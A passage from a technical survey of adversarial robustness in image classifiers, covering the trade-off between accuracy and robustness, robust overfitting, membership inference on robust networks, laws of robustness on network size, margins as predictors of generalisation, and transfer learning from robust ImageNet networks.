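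The accuracy gap between robust and standard networks has also narrowed. The average accuracy of new robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 stayed between 84.6% and 88.4% from 2018 to 2022, then reached 93.2% in 2023 and 91.4% in 2024. On ImageNet, the average for robust networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The best standard ImageNet network rose only from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to under 14.

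### How reliable the matches are

The gap to the best standard network overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the two networks also differ in design and data. The best standard ImageNet network, CoCa, learned from billions of images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks used no extra data. Excluding standard networks with extra data should remove the difference in data, but the highest accuracy stays at exactly 91.0%, so the filter seems not to have excluded CoCa. Bunzel warns that the leaderboard's labels for extra data are imperfect.

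Matching networks by design is fairer, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate, and some on CIFAR-100 appear to be wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has 75.13% accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its match, a standard WideResNet-40-8. That would give the WideResNet-40-8 95.34% accuracy, which is its figure for CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A standard WideResNet-28-10, from the same family, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The error probably affects other networks too, because the average accuracy of the CIFAR-100 matches works out at 84.1%, higher than that of the WideResNet-28-10. The average gap of 13.96 points for exact matches is therefore more reliable than 17.47, although it is based on only ten networks.

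On CIFAR-10, comparing robust networks with approximately matched standard networks can make the loss of accuracy look too small. Bunzel counts two robust networks that are more accurate than their standard match, but the reported accuracies imply at least three. Two are in the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 setting and lead their approximate matches by 0.40 and 0.17 points. A standard WideResNet-28-10, at 96.0%, would be more accurate than both, since no robust network in that setting exceeds 95.74%. The third is on ImageNet and leads by 0.39 points, but the standard ImageNet networks used the original training recipes, and newer recipes would probably have made them more accurate.

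Extra data also makes the loss in accuracy look somewhat smaller, because about a quarter of the robust networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used it, while the matched standard networks generally did not. Despite these problems, the average loss for exact matches in that setting is 7.92 points, close to the 7.9 points in the more controlled comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues.

The yearly figures also need care, because they average whatever networks researchers submitted that year and the leaderboard of standard networks is incomplete. That leaderboard lists 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy up to 2018, although the WideResNet paper had reported 96.0% in 2016. The gap for 2018 therefore looks smaller than it was.

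### More data and larger networks

If Yang and colleagues are right that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, better methods should reduce it. So far, more training data has helped most clearly, as in the self-training experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues. Researchers have since used generative models to produce new training images, as many as 50 million by 2023. The average accuracy of new robust CIFAR-10 networks jumped that year.

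Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much more data and larger networks can contribute. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures, then fitted a formula to the results:

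loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. Better images change both B and E. The loss combines errors on ordinary and attacked images, so a lower loss can reflect improvement on either.

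A network trained on 300 million generated images, with computation divided between network size and data according to the formula, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 3 points above the previous record. A network one third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 1 point higher than it did, so some of the earlier shortfall came from inefficient training.

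The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with these methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The study's best network used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the pictures that attacks had produced against this network, and estimated that people would also score only about 90%. About one in ten of the altered pictures no longer fitted its original label. For example, people no longer agreed that one picture of a horse showed a horse. The study was small, and changes made to fool a robust network tend to fool people more than changes made to fool a standard one. Even so, the result challenges Raghunathan and colleagues' assumption that a permitted change never alters what a picture shows.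 Where that assumption fails, robust accuracy counts a correct reading of the altered picture as an error, as it did on the constructed data set.

### Mixed classifiers and new training methods

Another way to recover accuracy is to combine a robust network with an accurate standard one. *MixedNUTS* (2024), by Yatong Bai and colleagues, does this without retraining either network. It averages their outputs after adjusting the robust network's scores so that its confident answers count for more. This helps because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. An attacker who fools the standard network must then also overcome the robust network's confidence.

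On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixture has 95.19% accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 83.08%, about 8 points higher than that of the most robust network in *VanillaBench* (75.13%), and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, about 3 points lower (44.78%). The drawback is that the user must run both networks, which together have about 500 million weights.

Newer training methods try to avoid changes to the network that harm accuracy without adding robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training pictures that the network labels correctly but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can change the label. When they weakened the attacks on these pictures during training, accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening the attacks on all the other pictures made the network much less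 robust. Full-strength attacks on the pictures closest to the boundary therefore seem to reduce accuracy while adding almost no robustness, at least for the medium-sized ResNet-18 in this CIFAR-10 experiment.

Others limit which weights adversarial training may change. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, used adversarial training to adapt networks already trained on ImageNet to new data. They found that 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total training signal, so they updated only those. A vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, was 3.04 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and 2.83 points more accurate under PGD when trained this way than with LoRA, a common method that trains small added components. It was also more robust than a network with every weight updated.

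They call the selected weights "robustness-critical", but their test suggests that these weights also matter for ordinary accuracy. Setting the top 5% to zero in a robust network reduced accuracy under attack from 43.60% to 3.70%, and ordinary accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Removing a random 5% reduced them by only about 4 and 3 points, respectively.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train two copies of a network, one on ordinary pictures and the other on adversarial ones, each with its own settings. They keep a running average of the copies' weights, which becomes the final network, and periodically restart both copies from it so that they do not drift too far apart. They report a better balance of accuracy and robust accuracy than from training one network on both goals at once.

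### Adversarial examples that improve accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), Xie and colleagues used adversarial examples to make networks more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their method, AdvProp, changes *batch normalisation*, a common component that rescales the numbers passing through a layer according to their mean and spread over the current batch of pictures.

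Adversarial pictures produce numbers inside the network with a different mean and spread from those of ordinary pictures, so statistics computed over a mixed batch suit neither kind well. AdvProp therefore uses one set of statistics for ordinary pictures and another for adversarial ones, while both kinds train the same remaining weights. The developer discards the adversarial set after training. With this method, EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%.

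AdvProp shows that training on adversarial examples can improve accuracy, but not that a network can become robust without losing accuracy. The final network uses the statistics for ordinary pictures, and training never requires it to label adversarial pictures correctly with those statistics. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from a procedure that does not aim for robustness to attack, unlike the adversarial training used for the networks in *VanillaBench*.

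### When a classifier controls a robot

When a network controls a machine, it matters where the extra mistakes fall, and a loss of a few points on a test set doesn't show this. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) studied a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network reads hand gestures from a camera to switch the following mode on or off. Another takes 541 distance measurements from a laser scanner and chooses one of seven movements. They tested each network in seven scenarios, such as driving around boxes or reading gestures against direct sunlight.

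They trained the gesture network against attacks that could change each pixel value by 0, 1 or 2 steps out of 255, where 0 means ordinary training.

| Training budget | Accuracy on held-back pictures | Gestures misread in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

The laser network's training method proves a safety property: the network must not choose a forward movement if an obstacle is within 20 centimetres in front. Stricter levels of the property cover more situations. At level 1, the rule applies only when three neighbouring laser beams detect the obstacle, while at level 2 one beam is enough. Level 3 also allows larger distances on the other beams.

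| Safety level | Accuracy on held-back scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network was the only one to complete every scenario, but an attacker could make it choose "forward" even when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead. The networks proven not to fail this way drove worse in normal use.

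Lechner and colleagues describe three kinds of error that adversarial training can introduce. A *transient* error is a mistake on an input whose close neighbours the network handles correctly. A *conditional* error is poor performance in only one part of the input space, and a *systematic* error is poor performance everywhere.

The experiments support these categories unevenly, with the best evidence for conditional errors. The stricter networks failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed, and the level 1 and 2 networks failed only while moving forward, close to the situations that the safety rule covers. The researchers classed the gesture mistakes as transient because they occurred across all the scenarios, but did not check whether the network read nearly identical pictures correctly, as the definition requires. They observed no systematic errors, and derived them only as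 an extreme case of conditional errors. Their main theorem states that average loss is higher outside the protected situations than inside. It assumes that the overall training loss is at least as high as the limit guaranteed inside them, which is already close to the conclusion.

Lechner, Amini and colleagues later tested 456 models to find out whether newer methods would help (*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, 2022). They repeated the gesture and laser tasks and added a simulated car that steers by camera.

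Combining several improvements helped most. On the gesture task, the combination was larger vision transformers with *adversarial weight perturbation*, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The largest transformer, trained this way with a budget of 8 steps, had 88.9% accuracy on newly collected pictures and 89.7% robust accuracy on the validation pictures. The same network with ordinary training had 85.9% and 20.8%, so adversarial training doesn't seem to have reduced its accuracy, though the 3-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. A much smaller transformer with ordinary training was the most accurate of all, at 94.1%, about 5 points above the robust network, but it had almost no robustness.

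The driving results were less encouraging. Most standard networks stayed on the road in all 200 simulated runs in summer and winter, the conditions in their training data. Larger networks and transformers did better than the baseline when trained against strong attacks, but no network drove safely at the largest attack budgets. Adversarial training also made every design worse in autumn and at night, which the training data did not include.

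Making the laser network larger did little on its own to improve its accuracy. Lechner and colleagues cite a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting n examples smoothly requires roughly n × d weights, where d is the number of inputs. For 2,705 training scans of 541 measurements each, that is about 1.5 million weights, and the original network had only 360,000. But at safety level 1, networks with 1.4, 3.2 and 5.7 million weights had accuracies of 78.6%, 77.4% and 78.7%, so passing the theoretical minimum made no clear difference. Earlier tests on the physical robot had suggested that acceptable driving requires at least 80% accuracy, and none of the networks with a safety guarantee reached that level.

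## Robustness and generalisation from training data to new data

Accurate classifiers still mislabel some new pictures, and an adversarial example is also a mislabelled picture. If these were the same kind of mistake, a network that generalised better would also be harder to fool. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that the link between generalisation and robustness depends on whether the altered picture still looks like real data.

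### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and almost any such list chosen at random looks like static. Realistic pictures of a letter make up a tiny fraction of all possible lists. A few kinds of change, such as turning the letter or thickening its strokes, lead from one realistic picture to another. Researchers call this thin, curved set of realistic pictures the *data manifold*. An attacker who can change any pixel can easily leave the manifold. In handwriting data sets, for example, some background pixels have the same value in every real picture, so even a faint speck there makes a picture unlike the data.

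Stutz and colleagues built a data set, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. A program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifts, shears, scales and rotates each at random, so the program's settings describe every possible picture. They also used the real data sets EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces). For each class in the real data sets, they trained a generative model that turns a code of ten numbers into a picture resembling the training pictures.

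They then ran two kinds of attack. The ordinary attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes looked like random noise. The on-manifold attack changed the program's settings or the ten-number code and generated a new picture from them. It rotated letters, removed the tail of an 8 or took the collar off a pullover. Because each generative model had learned only one class, the new picture should still belong to that class. Stutz and colleagues count an altered picture as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable. They therefore reject the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed data set, which makes the opposite label more probable.

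To check whether ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, they searched for the closest picture that the FONTS program could draw. This was nearly always the original test picture, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. They explain that a well-trained network has a loss near zero everywhere on the manifold, so the loss rises fastest in a direction that leaves it. The measurement only weakly supports this explanation, because a random change would also point almost entirely off the manifold. The program has six settings for moving and reshaping a letter, so the manifold around a picture has only six dimensions out of 784.

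### Which adversarial examples are generalisation errors

Stutz and colleagues regard an on-manifold adversarial example as an ordinary generalisation error because it could have turned up in the test set. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks at each size. Test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training set grew. The relationship was close on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less realistic. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except on adversarially trained networks.

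Test error and the success rate of attacks can differ. Test error is the share of pictures a network gets wrong, but an attack succeeds on a correctly labelled picture if it finds an error anywhere nearby, so a few errors could make many pictures vulnerable. In the experiment, better generalisation reduced both measures on these data sets.

The evidence that ordinary robustness is independent of generalisation is less convincing. A budget of 0.3 is so large that attacks on standard networks usually succeed. In one network design the success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error, which is too high to show whether some networks are more fragile than others. On CelebA, however, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the change needed for an attack to succeed, which doesn't have this problem, and reached the same conclusion.

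If on-manifold examples are realistic and correctly labelled, training on them should improve accuracy, because they add data where the network is weak. This worked well on FONTS, especially with few training pictures. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were poorer. Training instead on pictures altered by the shifts, shears, scalings and rotations that were worst for the network restored the benefit on both datasets, and helped more than choosing these changes at random. But when a single generative model covered all the classes, some altered pictures crossed into another class but kept their old label, and training on them slightly reduced accuracy.

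Ordinary adversarial training has no such reason to improve accuracy, because the network must learn its actual task and also learn to ignore noise patterns that real pictures never contain. On FONTS, adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data as standard training to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a network can be both robust and accurate if it has enough data. Photographs may need far more than twice as much, since Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 500,000 extra images and these were still less accurate than a standard network.

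### Why robust learning needs more data

Robustness on the training images often fails to carry over to new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. Their model has two classes, and each feature of an example is that feature's average for the class plus normally distributed noise.

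Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with noise of standard deviation 5. The learner doesn't know these averages, so it takes one training example from the positive class and uses its features as weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products. Most of the noise cancels in this sum, so the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate.

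If an attacker can change every feature by 0.5, a tenth of the size of the noise, robust accuracy falls to almost zero. The attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the attacker can use every weight even though each is mostly noise. Averaging ten training examples removes much of the noise from the weights, which raises robust accuracy above 99%.

In Schmidt and colleagues' data set, when one example is enough for accuracy, a number proportional to ε²√d is enough for robustness, where d is the number of features and ε is the most an attacker can change each one. They also proved that no learning method can succeed with many fewer (the lower limit is smaller by a factor of log d). For a fixed ε, four times as many features therefore require roughly twice as many examples. A classifier that uses the true averages is both accurate and robust here, whereas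 in Tsipras and colleagues' data set more data can't remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

The extra data needed also depends on the kind of input. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1, similar to MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because rounding undoes the attacker's changes. Adding a rounding step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the data they needed, so success on MNIST is a poor predictor of success on harder data sets.

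Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network had about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures but only 47% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy on its training pictures was about 50 points higher. On SVHN, accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. The extra examples don't all need labels. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) cites several studies in which unlabelled data allowed robust learning with no more labelled examples than ordinary learning needs.

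### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train standard networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new data tends to keep improving or level off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training for this long seriously harms robustness on new data. After a certain point, the network becomes more robust on its training pictures but less robust on test pictures. They call this *robust overfitting*.

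The CIFAR-10 training runs followed the usual practice of reducing the size of the weight adjustments twice, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first reduction and then declined. Smoother schedules also led to overfitting and reached a lower peak robust accuracy. The same pattern appeared on four data sets, with ℓ∞ perturbation budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

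| Data set | Highest robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

With ℓ2 budgets, the loss ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet.

The remedy is *early stopping*. The developer sets aside some training pictures, measures robust accuracy on them as training proceeds, and keeps the version of the network that scores highest. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures set aside, a ResNet-18 selected this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. The best version at any point in training had 53.3%, so early stopping recovered nearly all of the lost robust accuracy.

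Early stopping also explains some apparent progress in training methods. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for their method, which looked like a large improvement on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best point and reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack. When they ran Zhang and colleagues' method to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

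Other common remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, blanking out patches of the training pictures and blending pairs of pictures, did no better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data, combined with early stopping, gave a clear further gain, to 59.8%. Larger networks were more robust both at their best point and at the end of training, but they still lost robustness between the two.

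### Finding out who was in the training data

A network that behaves differently on its training data than on new data can reveal which records it was trained on. In a *membership inference* attack, an attacker who has a record tries to work out whether the network was trained on it. If a hospital trained the network on its patients' records, the attacker can learn that someone was a patient there.

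Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks that infer whether a picture was in the training data work better on robust networks. The simplest attack classifies a picture as training data if the network's confidence in the right label exceeds a threshold. Their new attack first alters the picture with PGD and then checks the confidence. Adversarial training makes a network's predictions stable around its training pictures, but much of this stability doesn't extend to new ones. The network therefore tends to stay confident in the right label for altered training pictures, but not for many altered test pictures.

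The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks. Half the pictures came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the more successful of the two attacks.

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD, training pictures | Accuracy under PGD, test pictures | Correct guesses about membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Plain PGD training | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
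| Zhang and colleagues' method | 76.1% | 46.5% | 67.1% |

The two robust networks are equally robust on test pictures, but the one with the larger gap in robustness between training and test pictures reveals more about which pictures it was trained on. The gap alone accounts for most of this leak. Guessing "training picture" whenever the network withstood the PGD attack would be right 74.7% of the time for plain PGD training and 64.8% for Zhang and colleagues' method.

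Correct guesses also rose from 55.9% to 68.8% on Yale Face, a set of face photographs, and from 57.1% to 64.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Song and colleagues measure the attacker's *advantage* as twice the number of percentage points by which correct guesses exceed 50%. On Yale Face, one method that trains networks for certification gave the attacker 4.5 times the advantage that standard training did. These are worst-case figures for the simple attack, because Song and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for the attacker.

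Since the leak follows the gap, early stopping might reduce it without making the network less robust. The plain PGD network's 46.6% robust accuracy is close to what Rice and colleagues measured after overfitting, and well below their peak. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the relationship between robustness and privacy as unresolved, citing some studies in which the two support each other and others in which they conflict.

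### How large a robust network must be

A network generally needs about as many weights as training examples to fit them all. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take d times as many, where d is the number of inputs. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant*, L, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. A small L means that no small change to a picture can alter the output much. For n training examples and p weights, the law is, up to constants and logarithms:

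L ≥ √(n × d / p)

A network with only n weights has an L of at least about √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10, with its 3,072 input values per image. Reducing L to about 1 takes n × d weights.

The proof relies on counting the functions a network could represent. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property called *isoperimetry*. If the labels are random, the chance that a given smooth function fits all n examples is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to be likely to fit.

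The law therefore applies only when the labels contain some noise and the network's training error is lower than any predictor could achieve without fitting that noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training before the network fits the noise, and they cite the success of early stopping as support. They also show that n × (d + 1) weights are enough for a smooth fit in the cases they consider, by placing a small smooth bump around each training example.

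Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, but called the comparison highly speculative. Multiplying the 60,000 training pictures by their 784 pixels gives a requirement of 47 million weights. Because handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke instead used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which lowers the requirement to about 1 to 10 million. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion weights, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

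Bubeck and Sellke's law gives the minimum number of parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly, but reaching that minimum doesn't guarantee robustness on new data. Lechner and colleagues' networks for laser data passed the minimum without a clear gain in accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke leave the relationship between a smooth fit and robust generalisation as an open problem.

The strength of the result also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that data without this property may not require n × d weights. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one of the bounds for general distributions grows only as n^(1/d). For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.014, so this bound puts almost no limit on smoothness. In *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024) kept the original proof idea but extended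 the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes those commonly used to train classifiers.

The Lipschitz constant doesn't suit classifiers well, because a label changes abruptly at the decision boundary, and doubling the scores behind the labels doubles their Lipschitz constant without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses *class stability*, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, it proves that a classifier with p weights that fits noisy data too closely has a class stability of at most about √(p / (n × d)). With n weights this is about 1/√d, and a large average distance again requires about n × d weights. This proof covers a finite set of classifiers. For networks whose weights vary continuously, the paper proves a similar law for a stricter measure, the winning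 score's average lead over the next-highest score, divided by the scores' Lipschitz constant.

Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 tested the prediction with networks of different widths, all trained to at least 99% accuracy on the training data. Wider networks had higher class stability, which is the average distance from an image to the decision boundary. However, many images can lie very close to the boundary even when the average distance is large, so high class stability doesn't imply high robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget.

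### Whether margins predict generalisation

The distance from a picture to the decision boundary is called its *margin*. If larger margins meant better generalisation, a developer could use them to compare networks without test data. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, tested whether networks with larger average margins had higher test accuracy. The test used eight collections of image classifiers from PGDL, a public benchmark. The networks in each collection differ in features such as depth and width. Mouton averaged the margins of up to 5,000 training pictures per network.

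The results use Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Spearman's ρ but depends only on how many pairs of networks the margins rank correctly.

| Where the margin is measured | Average correlation | Lowest of the eight | Highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the picture, any direction | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.66 |
| In the first hidden layer | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.79 |
| In the picture, along a few main directions | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

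Ordinary margins, measured as the distance from the input picture to the nearest decision boundary, predict test accuracy poorly. Mouton's explanation, which draws on Stutz and colleagues, is that the nearest boundary usually lies off the manifold, where test pictures never fall, so the distance to it has little to do with test accuracy. Measurement error doesn't explain the poor predictions, because a quicker and less exact method gave a slightly higher average, 0.24.

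The last row of the table shows the results of a test of this explanation. Mouton found the directions in which the training pictures vary most and allowed the search for the boundary to move only along the top three to eight of these. The resulting changes are easy to see, such as a faint shoe appearing over a pair of trousers. Margins measured this way had an average correlation of 0.66, which means that they put about 83% of pairs in the right order, compared with about 59% for ordinary margins. As Mouton allowed more directions on two of the collections, the correlation fell towards that of ordinary margins. The restricted margins are still unreliable, because on one collection their correlation was only 0.22, half that of ordinary margins.

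In later experiments by von Berg and colleagues, average distance and test accuracy rose together as networks became wider, which seems more favourable to ordinary margins. But these experiments varied only the width within each design, whereas the benchmark networks differ in several ways at once. Ordinary margins may therefore help to rank networks that differ only in size, but fail when their designs also differ.

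Neither study shows that enlarging the margins would improve generalisation. Adversarial training enlarges ordinary margins directly, and on photographs it usually lowers test accuracy.

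## Robust networks as a starting point for new tasks

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on the task it is trained for, but developers often want a network for a different task. In *transfer learning*, they take a network already trained on a large data set such as ImageNet and adapt it to the new task. Someone with 6,667 labelled pictures of 100 kinds of aircraft, for example, would usually do this rather than train a network from scratch.

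Developers reuse the network's *features*, the numbers that its second-to-last layer computes from a picture. The last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of these features, with different weights for each label. In *fixed-feature* transfer, the developer trains only a new last layer for the new labels and keeps the other weights fixed. In *full-network* transfer, the developer retrains every weight, starting from the old values. This takes more computation but usually gives higher accuracy.

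Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that robust networks often transferred better than standard ones despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, which suggested that robust networks would be a poor choice.

They trained four networks on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50). They trained each one in the ordinary way and also adversarially, with nine limits on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, from 0.01 to 5. A perturbation of size 3, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, changes each colour value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale. They then adapted the networks to twelve smaller data sets. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures for the best standard and the best robust network,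 averaged over ten runs.

| New data set | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Full network, standard | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
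| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |

With fixed features, the robust networks beat the standard networks by 5.2 points on average, but by only 2.7 if we leave out the two CIFAR data sets. Retraining the whole network reduced the average lead to 0.8 points. The robust networks were then ahead by about 0.5 to 3 points on eight data sets and within 0.2 points of the standard networks on the other four.

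Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50 networks as the starting point for systems that locate or outline objects in photographs. The best robust starting point beat their standard one on every task, although a differently trained standard ResNet-50 scored 0.07 points higher on one of them.

### Where the advantage disappears

The best budget varied greatly between data sets, and a budget that helped on one could sharply reduce accuracy on another. These are the fixed-feature results for ResNet-50, with its ImageNet accuracy in the first row.

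| Data set | Standard | Budget 0.5 | Budget 3 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original task) | 75.80% | 73.16% | 62.83% | 56.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 91.10% | 94.77% | 94.16% |
| Cars | 44.52% | 47.28% | 40.34% | 36.32% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 47.48% | 37.10% | 30.95% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 89.57% | 82.54% | 76.69% |

At a budget of 3, the robust network was 13 points less accurate than the standard one on ImageNet. It was 15 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 but 11 points less accurate on bird species. Salman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrained six other network designs in full. With a budget of 3, all six were more accurate than their standard versions on both CIFAR datasets and less accurate on Caltech-256, Cars, Flowers and Pets. Small networks benefited less from robustness. When ResNet-18's features were kept fixed, the standard version was more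 accurate than all nine robust ones on textures, pets and scenes.

Some of the smaller gains may have little to do with robustness. On Food and SUN397, the widest network gained 4.2 and 2.8 points with fixed features, while none of the other three designs gained even half a point. The widest network's full gain appeared at the smallest budget, 0.01, and larger budgets only reduced it. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that size alters each pixel value by less than a hundredth of an 8-bit step. Training with such small changes can hardly have made the network robust, so some other difference between the two training runs seems a more likely cause. The CIFAR gains are more convincing because they appear in all four designs and mostly grow with the budget up to 3.

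### Why a less accurate network can transfer better

Salman and colleagues propose that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each improve transfer, so a gain in robustness can outweigh a loss of accuracy. If so, accuracy should still predict transfer among equally robust networks. This held for the six designs trained with a budget of 3, where ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after full retraining, compared with 79% for the standard versions of the same designs.

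They attribute the different budgets to how fine the distinctions between classes are. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes smaller than the training budget. If two bird species differ only in a small patch of plumage, a large budget can teach the network to ignore that patch. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide, so the developer has to enlarge them to about seven times that width to fit an ImageNet network. Each original pixel then covers about 49 new ones, which makes the differences between classes large compared with the budget.

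To test this, they shrank the pictures in all twelve data sets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Large budgets now helped on nearly all of the data sets. With fixed ResNet-50 features, a budget of 3 raised accuracy on Cars from 13.2% to 24.2%, although it had lowered accuracy on the original pictures. On Caltech-101, the same budget raised accuracy from 56.6% to 78.9%.

The result fits their explanation, but shrinking a picture also blurs it. Standard networks may do badly on enlarged pictures because they rely on fine detail that the shrinking removed, while robust networks rely on coarser patterns that survive. Salman and colleagues don't regard the experiment as conclusive. Either explanation gives developers a reason to choose a large budget for blurry pictures and a small one, or none, for sharp pictures of similar-looking classes.

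### Reconstructing pictures from features

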